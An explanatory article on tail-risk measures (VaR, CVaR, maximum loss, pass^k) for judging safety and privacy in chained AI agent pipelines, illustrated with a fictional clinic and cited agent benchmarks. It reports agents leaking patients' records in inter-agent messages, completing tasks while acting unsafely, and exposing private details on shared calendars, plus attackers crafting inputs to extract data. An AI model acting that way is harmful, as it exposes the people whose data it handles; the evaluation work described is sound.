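# Worst-case and tail-risk objectives for safety and privacy in composed AI systems

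## Composed AI systems and four ways to score their losses

A composed AI system consists of several models or control policies, each of which does part of a job and passes its result on. Software companies chain language models that plan, write and test code, and robotics laboratories chain policies that each control a machine for one part of a longer task. Engineers usually judge such a system by how often it finishes the job. Under a worst-case or tail-risk objective, they instead look at how much damage it does on its bad runs, for example on the worst run in a hundred or the worst possible run. Banks have used such criteria since the late 1980s, and researchers now apply them to AI systems in which a rare run can injure someone or expose private data.

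Doctors at a clinic might ask an AI system to draft referral letters. A retrieval agent reads the doctor's request, searches the patient database and returns the passages that look relevant. A writing agent turns those passages into a letter. The letter is nearly always fine, and no record goes where it should not. Occasionally, the retrieval agent also returns other patients' files, which then end up with the writing agent, in a log and perhaps in the letter itself.

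### Agents, traces and agent graphs

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) define the parts of such a system precisely. An agent is a model or control policy that takes an input and produces an output and a trace, which is a record of what it did on the way. Formally, it is a function f that maps each input x to a probability distribution over pairs (t, y), where t is the trace and y the output. The trace is a trajectory for a robot and the intermediate text for a language model, which can include reasoning, web searches and the code it ran. The definition uses a distribution because the same input can lead to different traces and outputs, through chance in the model or its surroundings. Shabadi and Alur assume nothing about an agent's internals, only that one can run it and observe what it produces.

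A composition joins agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. In the clinic, a request x₁ is drawn from the mix of requests the doctors send. The retrieval agent takes x₁ and produces a trace t₁ and passages x₂; the writing agent takes x₂ and produces a trace t₂ and a letter x₃. The pair (t₁, t₂) records the whole run. Since the writing agent's only input is the retrieval agent's output, it can behave differently in the pipeline than in a test on its own, where its inputs come from another source.

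Often there are several agents to choose from at each step, and the possible compositions form an agent graph. This is a directed graph without cycles in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a composition. Each point stands for a kind of data, such as a request at the start, passages in the middle or a letter at the end. The formal definition allows at most one agent between any two points, so two alternative retrieval agents lead to separate middle points even if their passages look alike. A graph with ten intermediate stages of three points each, and an agent from every point to every point of the next stage, has 87 agents but 59,049 compositions, which is why Shabadi and Alur wrote an algorithm that searches the graph without trying every path.

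Most developers draw the graph the other way round. In LangGraph, Haystack and similar frameworks, the nodes are the steps (agents, tools, routers, points where a human must approve) and the edges carry data and control, as *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes. Converting one kind of graph into the other is mostly a matter of relabelling each agent node as an edge from the data before it to the data after it. Even then, a workflow in these frameworks can send a single run down several branches and merge the results, whereas a run through an agent graph follows only one of several alternative paths.

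An agent graph has no cycles, but many real systems have a critic that sends work back. *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent for open problems in mathematics, handles this by unrolling the loop between its author and critic agents for a fixed number of rounds. A clinic could do the same with a checking agent that may return a letter up to three times. The graph would then hold a copy of the writer and the checker for each round.

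### From a run to a number

A loss function assigns each trace a number that measures how badly the run violated a safety or privacy requirement, where higher is worse. For a drone that flies between rooms, Shabadi and Alur use the negative of the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle. A flight that clears every obstacle by at least two metres and comes no closer than that has a loss of −2, and one that comes within half a metre has a higher loss of −0.5. For an agent that looks up statistics, they suggest scoring how much of its output it made up, as judged by a second language model. They concede that a well-defined loss may not exist for language-model agents, and that judges and human annotators are costly and noisy, which makes every score computed from their ratings noisy too.

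For the clinic, the loss is the number of patient records that a run exposes to people or systems with no need of them.

The loss has to come from the trace because an output can be clean when the run was not. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a medical scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation, while its message to a second agent carried the patient's complete medical record. Anyone auditing the confirmation alone would have passed it. They then ran 1,000 scenarios on five language models, with a coordinating agent that delegated to a worker, and collected 4,979 usable traces. Sensitive data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of them and into the messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of traces the output was clean and something inside the system leaked. (Their abstract calls this 41.7% of violations, but the count is of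 traces. As a share of the traces that leaked anywhere it is about 60%.)

The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so its percentages are no guide to current systems. The definition of a leak is also strict, since a message between two agents of the same hospital counts whenever the receiving agent did not need the data, even if no outsider reads it. The reason for scoring the trace still applies despite both limitations.

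How finely a loss is graded matters as much as where it comes from. *AgentLeak* reports rates based on a yes-or-no loss, which counts one telephone number the same as an entire medical file. El Yagoubi and colleagues also designed a weighted score, with 1.0 for a diagnosis and 0.5 for an email address, but their tracing recorded only whether a channel had leaked, so they left the weighted results for later work. A yes-or-no loss limits tail criteria in a way that counting records does not. If every loss is 0 or 1, all bad runs are equally bad, and a tail measure can show little beyond how often they occur.

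When several agents run in sequence, one must also choose how to combine their losses. Shabadi and Alur define the loss of a composition as the maximum over its components, so a run in which retrieval exposes 10 records and writing exposes 3 has a loss of 10. Adding the two instead would give 13. The clinic's figures below are for the whole run, so they do not require this choice.

If the system runs ten thousand times on requests in the proportions that doctors actually send, the resulting losses approximate its loss distribution, which gives the probability of each size of loss. This distribution depends on both the system and its inputs. It can change if the clinic starts to take more patients with common surnames, even if the agents stay the same.

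Task success is a separate quantity that depends on whether the letter is correct and usable. A run can produce a correct letter and still expose a thousand records. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) automatically checks coding tasks for both completion and unintended harm. Frontier agents averaged over 95.1% task accuracy on it but only 37.0% safe success. The developers built the tasks to elicit this kind of failure, so the gap doesn't estimate everyday harm, but it does show that a high success rate does not establish that an agent is safe.

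Safety, fairness and privacy are separate from task success but still related to it. For example, an agent can avoid exposing any information by refusing every request, but then it completes no tasks. Shabadi and Alur call these properties orthogonal to task success, which is convenient for their theory but too strong as a general description.

### The mean, two tail measures and the maximum

Suppose that the clinic can choose among four pipelines. All the figures are fictitious.

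Pipeline A exposes 10 records in 3% of runs because it confuses patients who share a surname. Pipeline B attaches a full appointment list of 1,000 patients in 0.8% of runs. Pipeline C has a fault that releases an archive of 2,000 records in 0.01% of runs. These three pipelines expose nothing in their other runs. On every run, Pipeline D sends the patient's own record to an outside service that does not need it, so its loss is always 1.

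Write L for the loss of a run picked at random. The mean is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

E[L] = Σ ℓ · P(L = ℓ)

For pipeline B, the mean loss is 1,000 × 0.008 = 8 records per run. The mean depends on both how often losses occur and how large they are, but it is the same for many small losses as for a few very large ones with the same total.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, needs a risk level α, the small share of runs that counts as the tail. It is the smallest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α:

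VaR_α(L) = inf { q : P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α }

At α = 1%, VaR is the smallest number of records such that at least 99% of runs expose no more than that number. Pipeline A exposes no records in only 97% of runs, so its VaR is 10. Pipeline B exposes none in 99.2% of runs, so its VaR is 0.

The measure comes from banking. J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s and from 1990 included its figures in a report for the daily 4:15 treasury meeting (Holton, 2002, *History of Value-at-Risk*). The bank published its method for free as RiskMetrics in October 1994. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, adopted an amendment that from 1998 let banks use their own VaR models to set capital against market losses.

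Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst α share of runs. Many authors call it expected shortfall. The exact definition averages VaR over all the risk levels between 0 and α:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(L) dγ

The integral gives the average loss over the worst α share of runs. In 10,000 runs of pipeline B, the worst 100 include, on average, 80 that expose 1,000 records each and 20 that expose none, for an average of 800 records per run. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the average of the worst α share of a sample converges to the quantity in the formula as the sample grows. They also showed that CVaR and expected shortfall, which had been defined differently, are the same quantity.

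The integral for CVaR does not always equal the average of all losses at or above VaR, E[L | L ≥ VaR_α(L)], although this average is a common shortcut and Shabadi and Alur print the two as equal. They are equal when losses vary continuously, but can differ widely when losses are discrete, as counts of records are. Pipeline B has a VaR of 0 and every run has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut averages over all runs and gives 8 instead of the correct 800. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR is also wrong, since it gives 1,000.

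Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, state the correction. Let v be the VaR and m the shortcut's average. Then

CVaR_α(L) = m + (m − v) · (P(L ≥ v)/α − 1)

and for pipeline B this is 8 + 8 × (1/0.01 − 1) = 8 + 792 = 800. The slip does no harm to the way Shabadi and Alur compute CVaR, since they approximate the integral by averaging VaR at several levels. But it is an easy one to copy into code, and AI evaluations are exposed to it because any finite sample of runs is lumpy. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, a heavily cited paper from finance, gives the same reason for treating discrete losses with care: models there often rest on scenarios and finite samples.

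Differences in notation can also cause confusion. Emmer and colleagues write the level as 99% where others write 1%, and Acerbi and Tasche work with profits, so losses are their low values.

The fourth score is the maximum loss, here over the possible outcomes of a run:

max L = inf { q : P(L ≤ q) = 1 }

The maximum doesn't depend on probability, so a loss of 2,000 counts the same whether it occurs once in ten thousand runs or daily. The mean and the maximum are the two ends of CVaR. When α = 100%, the worst share includes all runs and CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR rises to the maximum. VaR isn't linked to the mean in this way and can even be lower than the mean, as it is for pipeline B.

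| Pipeline | Records exposed per run | Task success | Mean | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 3%, else 0 | 93% | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 with probability 0.8%, else 0 | 97% | 8 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| C | 2,000 with probability 0.01%, else 0 | 95% | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| D | always 1 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A clinic that chooses by task success picks pipeline B, which exposes about 80,000 records over 10,000 runs, more than five times as many as the other three pipelines combined. If the clinic chooses by mean loss, it picks C. Under VaR, B and C tie at 0. If the clinic breaks the tie by task success, it picks B again, even though B has the highest mean loss and the highest CVaR of the four. This illustrates the standard criticism of VaR, that it ignores how severe the losses beyond the threshold are.

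CVaR and the maximum both favour D because no run exposes more than one record. This result is slightly odd, since D never has a clean run and fails one letter in five. Whether the limit on exposure is worth a task success rate 15 points lower than C's depends on how much a breach of 2,000 records would harm the clinic, which none of the four scores measures.

Such disagreements also occur with real models. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harm from single language models, uses CVaR at the 95% level (α = 5%) as its main score. Models with similar average risk differed in the tail, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69 and Mistral-Large 5.99 on a logarithmic scale of combined harm. A low score may partly reflect refusals, because the study did not also require the models to be useful.

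The rankings also depend on α. At 5%, VaR is 0 for A, B and C, so it no longer separates them. At 0.5%, the VaR of B jumps from 0 to 1,000 because its bad runs exceed the share that VaR ignores, and C alone ranks first. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR has no such jumps. For B, it rises from 160 at 5% to 800 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.8%. By CVaR, D remains the choice at every α below 20%. Above 20%, C overtakes D because the average includes so many clean runs.

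## When a tail criterion fits better than average success

Pipeline B has the highest task success of the clinic's pipelines, but it also exposes the most records. The usual argument for using a tail criterion instead rests on four claims: success rates do not measure harm, good runs cannot make up for some harms, some harms end the deployment, and the losses fall on particular people. All four are largely true, but someone who favors averaging can accept most of them and still use the mean.

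### Four claims against the success rate

The best-supported claim is that success rates do not measure harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, takes tasks that an agent can already complete and adds a hazard to each. The agent's success rate was still 100%, but 37.8% of its runs were unsafe. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, planted attacks in office tasks and found that agents completed the task in 97% of their unsafe runs.

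Success is still some evidence of safety. Among the robot policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), failed runs broke a safety rule far more often than successful ones. A robot can look safe by standing still, but *SafeVLA-Bench* found no safe failures without contact in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite.

These findings don't yet justify a tail criterion, because if the problem is that nobody recorded the harm, the clinic can record it and measure the average harm.

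The claim that good runs cannot make up for some harms is harder to assess. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) tests agents on ordinary office requests. In one, a manager wants to meet with an employee, Quinn, to put her on a formal improvement plan. The agent is allowed to book the meeting, but if it writes the reason on the company-wide calendar, Quinn's colleagues can read it. Booking other meetings correctly does not undo that disclosure.

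Taken literally, the claim that nothing can make up for a leak is too strong, because any chance of a leak would then outweigh every benefit, and the clinic could not send letters by post either. A tail criterion such as VaR at 1% wouldn't rule out leaks anyway, since it puts no limit on what happens in the worst 1% of runs. More plausibly, good runs can compensate for a leak, but it takes a great many of them. A mean can account for this by weighting each leak as heavily as needed against the benefit of a letter.

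The success rate is an even worse guide when a harm can end the deployment. Suppose the clinic plans a million runs, but its directors will switch the system off after any breach of 1,000 records or more. Pipeline C, with one such breach in 10,000 runs, lasts about 10,000 runs on average and produces about 9,500 good letters. Pipeline B lasts 125 runs. Pipeline A never has a large breach and produces 930,000 good letters, although its success rate is two points lower than C's. The success rate is misleading here because it averages only over runs that take place, and most of C's planned runs never do. The clinic can still use an average if it averages over deployments instead of runs, because the expected number of good letters per deployment is far higher for A than for C.

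Finally, a mean over all runs lets other patients' gains offset one patient's loss, though the person whose file leaks may get nothing from the thousands of letters that went well. This is a serious moral objection to the mean, but it doesn't support a per-run tail criterion. Pipeline D, which CVaR at 1% ranks first, exposes every patient who gets a letter. Pipeline A's leaks repeatedly expose patients with common surnames, which a distribution of losses per run cannot show. A clinic that cares about individuals should calculate each patient's chance of exposure.

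### Putting severity into the loss

A defender of expected value has a good answer to most of this. A success rate is the mean of a poor score, which gives 1 to every correct letter and 0 to everything else. If the score also penalizes leaks, the mean reflects their severity. Suppose a good letter is worth 1 and each exposed record subtracts w. Pipeline B is then worth 0.97 − 8w per run and C is worth 0.95 − 0.2w, so B scores higher only if w is below about 0.0026, which means the clinic thinks a leaked record matters less than 1/390 as much as a good letter.

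The cost of a leak can also grow faster than the number of records leaked. If it grows as that number raised to a power k, pipeline C has the lowest expected cost when k is below about 1.08, A when k is between 1.08 and 1.52, and D when k is above 1.52. Pipeline A is a reasonable compromise between frequent small leaks and rare huge ones, but CVaR does not rank it first at any α.

Some published scores use the wrong severity scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide a system that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time. But its separate safety score is also based on an expected loss, since it equals one minus the probability of a violation times the mean severity of violations. Severities are set at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an agent that causes a catastrophe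 in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a minor slip in 4%. A defender of averaging would rightly blame the severity scale, which treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a minor slip.

A mean can therefore weigh severity, but the clinic still has to choose the scale. Nobody there knows whether the right exponent is 1.05 or 1.10, and the choice between C and A depends on it. The risk level α is arbitrary too. Still, a regulator can require "no more than ten records in 99% of runs", and the clinic can test for that without agreeing with the regulator on how severe a leak is.

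Steep scales can also make the mean depend on rare runs that testing may miss. All of C's expected loss comes from one run in 10,000, which a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing. At k = 2, C's expected loss is 400 per run, compared with 3 for A, and a test that misses the rare run would record none of C's loss.

### Expected utility and weighting by rank

Whether a scale for single outcomes can express every reasonable attitude to risk is an old dispute in decision theory. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, holds that one should choose the option with the highest value of

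EU = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how much the decision-maker values it. The case for it rests largely on consistency. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. The most disputed axiom is the Sure-Thing Principle: if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it does not occur.

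The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that expected utility theory confuses two kinds of caution. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. The theory can explain Bob's choice only with a utility function that flattens out, as if he valued the second $50 less, like Alice.

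Expressing caution only through the curve of a utility scale has odd consequences when the stakes rise. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Under expected utility with diminishing marginal utility, someone who at every level of wealth refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. A clinic that expresses all its caution through the curve of its loss scale could have a similar problem.

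Buchak's other main example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under expected utility, the preference in the first pair requires

0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1m)

and the preference in the second pair requires the opposite inequality. Defenders of the theory either call these preferences irrational or redescribe the outcomes, for example by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain nothing.

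Buchak changes the formula instead. Take a gamble that pays at least x₁ and, with probability p, the better amount x₂. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

where the function r says how much weight the decision-maker gives to a chance p of doing better than the minimum. With r(p) = p this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p² and money valued linearly, Bob's coin flip is worth $25. A convex r expresses risk aversion, and in the extreme case only the worst possible outcome counts, which is the rule known as maximin. With more than two outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each step up to the next outcome, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

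Economists developed formulas of this kind in the 1980s. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) explains that expected utility transforms only outcomes, Menahem Yaari's dual theory transforms only probabilities, and John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility transforms both.

VaR and CVaR belong to Yaari's side of the family, as *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) shows. For losses that are never negative, one can write each measure as

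∫₀^∞ g(P(L > x)) dx

with a different g. The mean uses g(s) = s. CVaR uses g(s) = min(s/α, 1), which multiplies small probabilities by 1/α, up to a limit of 1. VaR uses a step: g(s) is 0 for s up to α and 1 beyond it. Pipeline B loses 1,000 records with probability 0.008, so at α = 1% CVaR raises that probability to 0.8 and gives 800, while VaR lowers it to 0 and gives 0.

In Buchak's terms, CVaR is risk-averse because its risk function r is convex. VaR's r is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. CVaR's r is also flat over the best 99% of runs when α is 1%, so improving a pipeline's ordinary runs without changing the worst 1% does not improve its CVaR.

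Buchak's theory therefore gives CVaR a respectable philosophical basis, with two reservations. Buchak defends people's freedom to pursue their own aims cautiously or boldly, but a clinic takes risks on behalf of its patients, who may have different attitudes to risk. Both the theory and CVaR also violate the Sure-Thing Principle. Suppose that referral letters make up only 4% of the clinic's requests and that the rest expose nothing, whichever pipeline it installs. The mean favours pipeline C over pipeline D both for referral letters alone and over all requests, but the ranking by CVaR at 1% changes. For referral letters alone, CVaR is 20 for C and 1 for D, so D is better. Over all requests, it is 0.8 for C and 1 for D, so C is better, even though the pipelines differ only on referral letters.

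In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) describes how a bookmaker could exploit such reversals by offering a choice, revealing which event occurred, and then charging a fee to switch. Someone who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it is immune, and Briggs finds drawbacks on both sides of the debate. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise the related worry that risk-weighted theory draws its appeal from small, isolated gambles but applies to a person's whole situation. They show that Buchak's model is risk-seeking on one natural way of placing the Allais gambles in that wider context.

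Engineers need to decide what type of runs a tail measure covers, and how many, before they use it to compare pipelines. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that, among measures that reweight probabilities the way tail measures do, only the mean always keeps its ranking of two options when the same independent loss is added to both. Under any other such measure, the ranking of two pipelines may reverse between one run and a thousand.

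### From one run to a million

Over a million runs, pipeline C exposes 200,000 records on average and pipeline A exposes 300,000. C is better by expected exposure, which is two-thirds of A's for any number of runs.

C's per-run VaR at 1% is 0, but if runs fail independently, the chance of at least one 2,000-record breach in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The picture changes if the clinic applies VaR to the total number of records exposed:

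| Period | Mean, A | Mean, C | VaR at 1%, A | VaR at 1%, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 runs | 3,000 | 2,000 | about 3,400 | 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 300,000 | 200,000 | about 304,000 | about 248,000 |

By VaR, C is better for one run, A for 10,000 runs and C again for a million. Over 10,000 runs, C can have four breaches through bad luck. Over a million, chance matters less, and A is worse because its mean is higher. These figures assume that breaches are independent. If a faulty software update causes several breaches on the same day, the chance of at least one breach is below 63% for the same average number, but the damage is greater when breaches happen.

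To keep the chance of any breach in 10,000 runs to 1%, the clinic needs a per-run breach probability p that satisfies 1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01. That p is about one in a million, and C's rate is a hundred times that.

A limit of "1%" is therefore hard to interpret without a unit, such as a run, a user or a deployment. A doctor who sends 5,000 requests a year has a 39% chance of setting off C's breach at least once. A patient in the archive bears the risk from everyone's requests, so over 10,000 runs she has a 63% chance of exposure even if the clinic never writes a letter about her. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target that includes a unit, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The deployment is the natural unit for a harm that would end it, so the clinic could allow at most a 1% chance of any breach of 1,000 records or more in 10,000 runs.

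### Success on every one of k runs

AI developers increasingly report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds on each attempt with probability ρ, pass^k equals ρ^k. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain how to estimate pass^k. With c successes in N attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the N attempts. For 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, this gives 0.553. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.590, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

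Averaging success rates over tasks before squaring causes a different error. In one example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.35. Squaring the mean gives 0.12, but the true pass^2 is 0.19 because the agent is much more reliable on the easy tasks.

Two studies show how far the figures can fall. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench Verified, with ten runs per problem for each configuration. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Their Thinkingbox software checked whether the agent left the company's records in the right state.

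| Benchmark | Model | k | Average success | Success on all k runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are 9 points apart on average success but 30 points apart on pass^20. The average doesn't show how each model's failures are spread across tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard for Claude Opus 5, its pass^20 would be 0.03%. It is 47.5% because the model completes nearly half the tasks almost every time and fails more often on the others. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks.

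Other benchmarks show similar results. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents scored two to three times higher when one success in three attempts was enough than when all three attempts had to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little.

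These studies count failed tasks, which may not harm anyone. The BARC-Bench study applied the same idea to safety, with 110 office requests and five attempts at each. An attempt passed if the agent did nothing unsafe, even if it stopped to ask a question instead of finishing. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 9.1%. When a single safe attempt was enough, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, 51.8% to 46.4%. Li and colleagues selected tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these rates don't represent everyday office work. The language model that judged the attempts agreed with the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time.

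An all-of-k measure ignores severity, as does any score built on a yes-or-no loss. If the clinic scored its pipelines by the chance that five runs in a row expose nothing, C would get 99.95%, B 96.1%, A 85.9% and D 0%. B ranks above A even though B's leaks are a hundred times as large. C ranks first because its fault would appear in only about one in 2,000 sets of five runs.

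## Three meanings of worst case

People use "worst case" for at least three different quantities. The first is the loss of the worst component in a single run. If, on a bad run of pipeline A, the retrieval agent exposes 10 records and the writing agent puts 3 of them in the letter, this loss is 10. The second is the largest loss that A can have on the doctors' requests, which is also 10. The third is the largest loss over the inputs open to an attacker. It is 50,000, because an attacker might find a request that makes A return the files of all 50,000 patients in the database.

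| Maximum over | What varies | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The agents within a single run | max(L₁, …, Lₘ) |
| Outcomes | Chance and the ordinary mix of requests | inf { q : P(L ≤ q) = 1 } |
| Inputs | The request, which an attacker picks | max over x of R(L given x) |

R is the score the engineer chooses for runs on a fixed input x, such as the mean loss or the chance of any leak.

The maximum over components varies from run to run, so it still has to be summarised with a mean, a VaR, a CVaR or a maximum over outcomes. Shabadi and Alur minimise its VaR, and the first version of their paper called this quantile "worst-case risk". The term is misleading because VaR leaves out the worst α share of runs, which at α = 1% includes all of pipeline B's leaks.

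### The worst component of a run

A maximum over components suits a requirement that every part of a run has to meet. The value of max(L₁, …, Lₘ) is at most ℓ exactly when each of the losses is at most ℓ, so a limit on the maximum is the same limit on every agent. (This is also what lets the union bound relate the risk of a composition to the risks of its agents.)

For the drone that flies between rooms, taking the maximum is almost the only sensible way to combine losses. Suppose one policy flies the first leg and clears every obstacle by two metres, and another flies the second leg and comes within half a metre of an obstacle. Their losses are −2 and −0.5, so the maximum is −0.5. Measuring the whole flight at once gives the same number, because the flight's closest approach to an obstacle happens on one of its legs. Adding the losses would give −2.5, which is lower than either, so a flight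 would look safer the more legs it had.

Shabadi and Alur's other example is a system that plots a given country's literacy rate over five decades. One agent fetches text from UNESCO or the World Bank, and another writes a Python script to draw the graph. Each agent's loss is the amount of information it invented. If the retrieval agent invents a figure and the script agent faithfully plots it, the script agent's loss is 0, but the maximum loss still reflects the invention. The maximum is less convincing when both agents invent information. If one invents three figures and the other invents four, the graph contains seven invented figures, but the maximum is four.

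The same undercounting can be much worse in longer compositions. If ten agents each expose the records of 10 patients, with no overlap, the run exposes 100 patients, but the maximum for any one agent is 10. That maximum would still be 10 if nine of the agents were replaced with ones that expose no records.

Whether losses accumulate can depend on a small detail of the task. In one of Shabadi and Alur's simulations, a player with a limited battery carries boxes to different places, and each agent's loss is the number of steps for which it carries a box. The battery recharges at every delivery, so it only has to last for the longest carry, and the maximum loss is the right measure. If it recharged only at the end, it would have to last for all the carries combined, so the losses should be added. Most research on risk-sensitive planning adds losses, because they represent costs. Privacy loss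 also accumulates when a system releases information repeatedly.

Taking a maximum also requires a common scale. If the retrieval agent's loss is measured in records and the writing agent's in invented sentences, a loss of 10 can't be compared with a loss of 3. The clinic can divide each loss by the limit it sets for that agent, so that any value above 1 means a broken limit. This works well for checking limits but is less reliable for ranking compositions, since the agent with the tightest limit can dominate the score. Noisy judges also bias the maximum upward, because it tends to select the component whose score has the largest upward error. If ten agents are equally clean and their scores carry independent, normally distributed noise, the maximum is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A long composition can therefore look riskier than a short one even when it isn't.

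When one component backs up another, the maximum of their losses overstates the harm. Suppose the clinic cares only about what ends up in letters, and adds a filter to pipeline A that stops nine out of ten bad retrievals before they reach the writing agent. Letters now contain other patients' records in 0.3% of runs, and VaR at 1% falls from 10 to 0. The maximum over components doesn't change, because it still counts the retrieval agent's mistake in full in 3% of runs. When two safeguards must both fail before anyone is harmed, the minimum of their losses is a more accurate measure.

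### The worst possible outcome

*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* describes maximin as valuing a prospect by its worst possible final outcome. Maximin is the extreme case of risk aversion in Buchak's theory. For losses, it means choosing the option with the smallest maximum loss. The rule requires only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, not probabilities or a severity scale, so it is attractive to a clinic that cannot agree on how bad a large leak is.

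Maximin was the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, according to the economist John Harsanyi (1975) in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Harsanyi thought it absurd. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin picks the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to such conclusions because it violates continuity, meaning that it lets an event decide the choice no matter how small the event's probability.

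The target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for certain principles of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. But he never recommended maximin for choices in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry sets out three conditions under which Rawls thought it rational: there is little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the worst outcome of the option maximin selects is good enough that the chooser cares little about doing better, and every other option has outcomes the chooser could not live with. Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role. It also mattered that the choice was final, with no later chance to recover from a bad result.

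Harsanyi replied that maximin gives reasonable advice only where expected utility gives much the same advice, a claim that is hard to refute. The encyclopedia entry compares a lottery that pays 0 or n with one that pays 1/n or 1. If n is 100 and the prizes are in dollars, maximin recommends the lottery that pays a cent or a dollar over the one that pays nothing or $100. That choice is unreasonable unless the person needs the cent to stay alive. In that case, winning nothing means death, and expected utility also recommends the second lottery if the utility of death is low enough.

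In a later reply, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty and the principle of favouring a society's worst-off members "two very different things". Rawls also argued that the principle was not meant for small-scale cases, such as a doctor choosing between two patients. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients. However, Harsanyi conceded that maximin can be a useful approximation, for example in studies of income tax, because it needs less detailed information about how much each person values money.

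The precautionary principle is the idea that one should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete. Peterson showed that some precise versions of it conflict with other criteria of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these results to cases where probabilities are missing or values are hard to compare, so unknown probabilities are not enough to justify every cautious rule.

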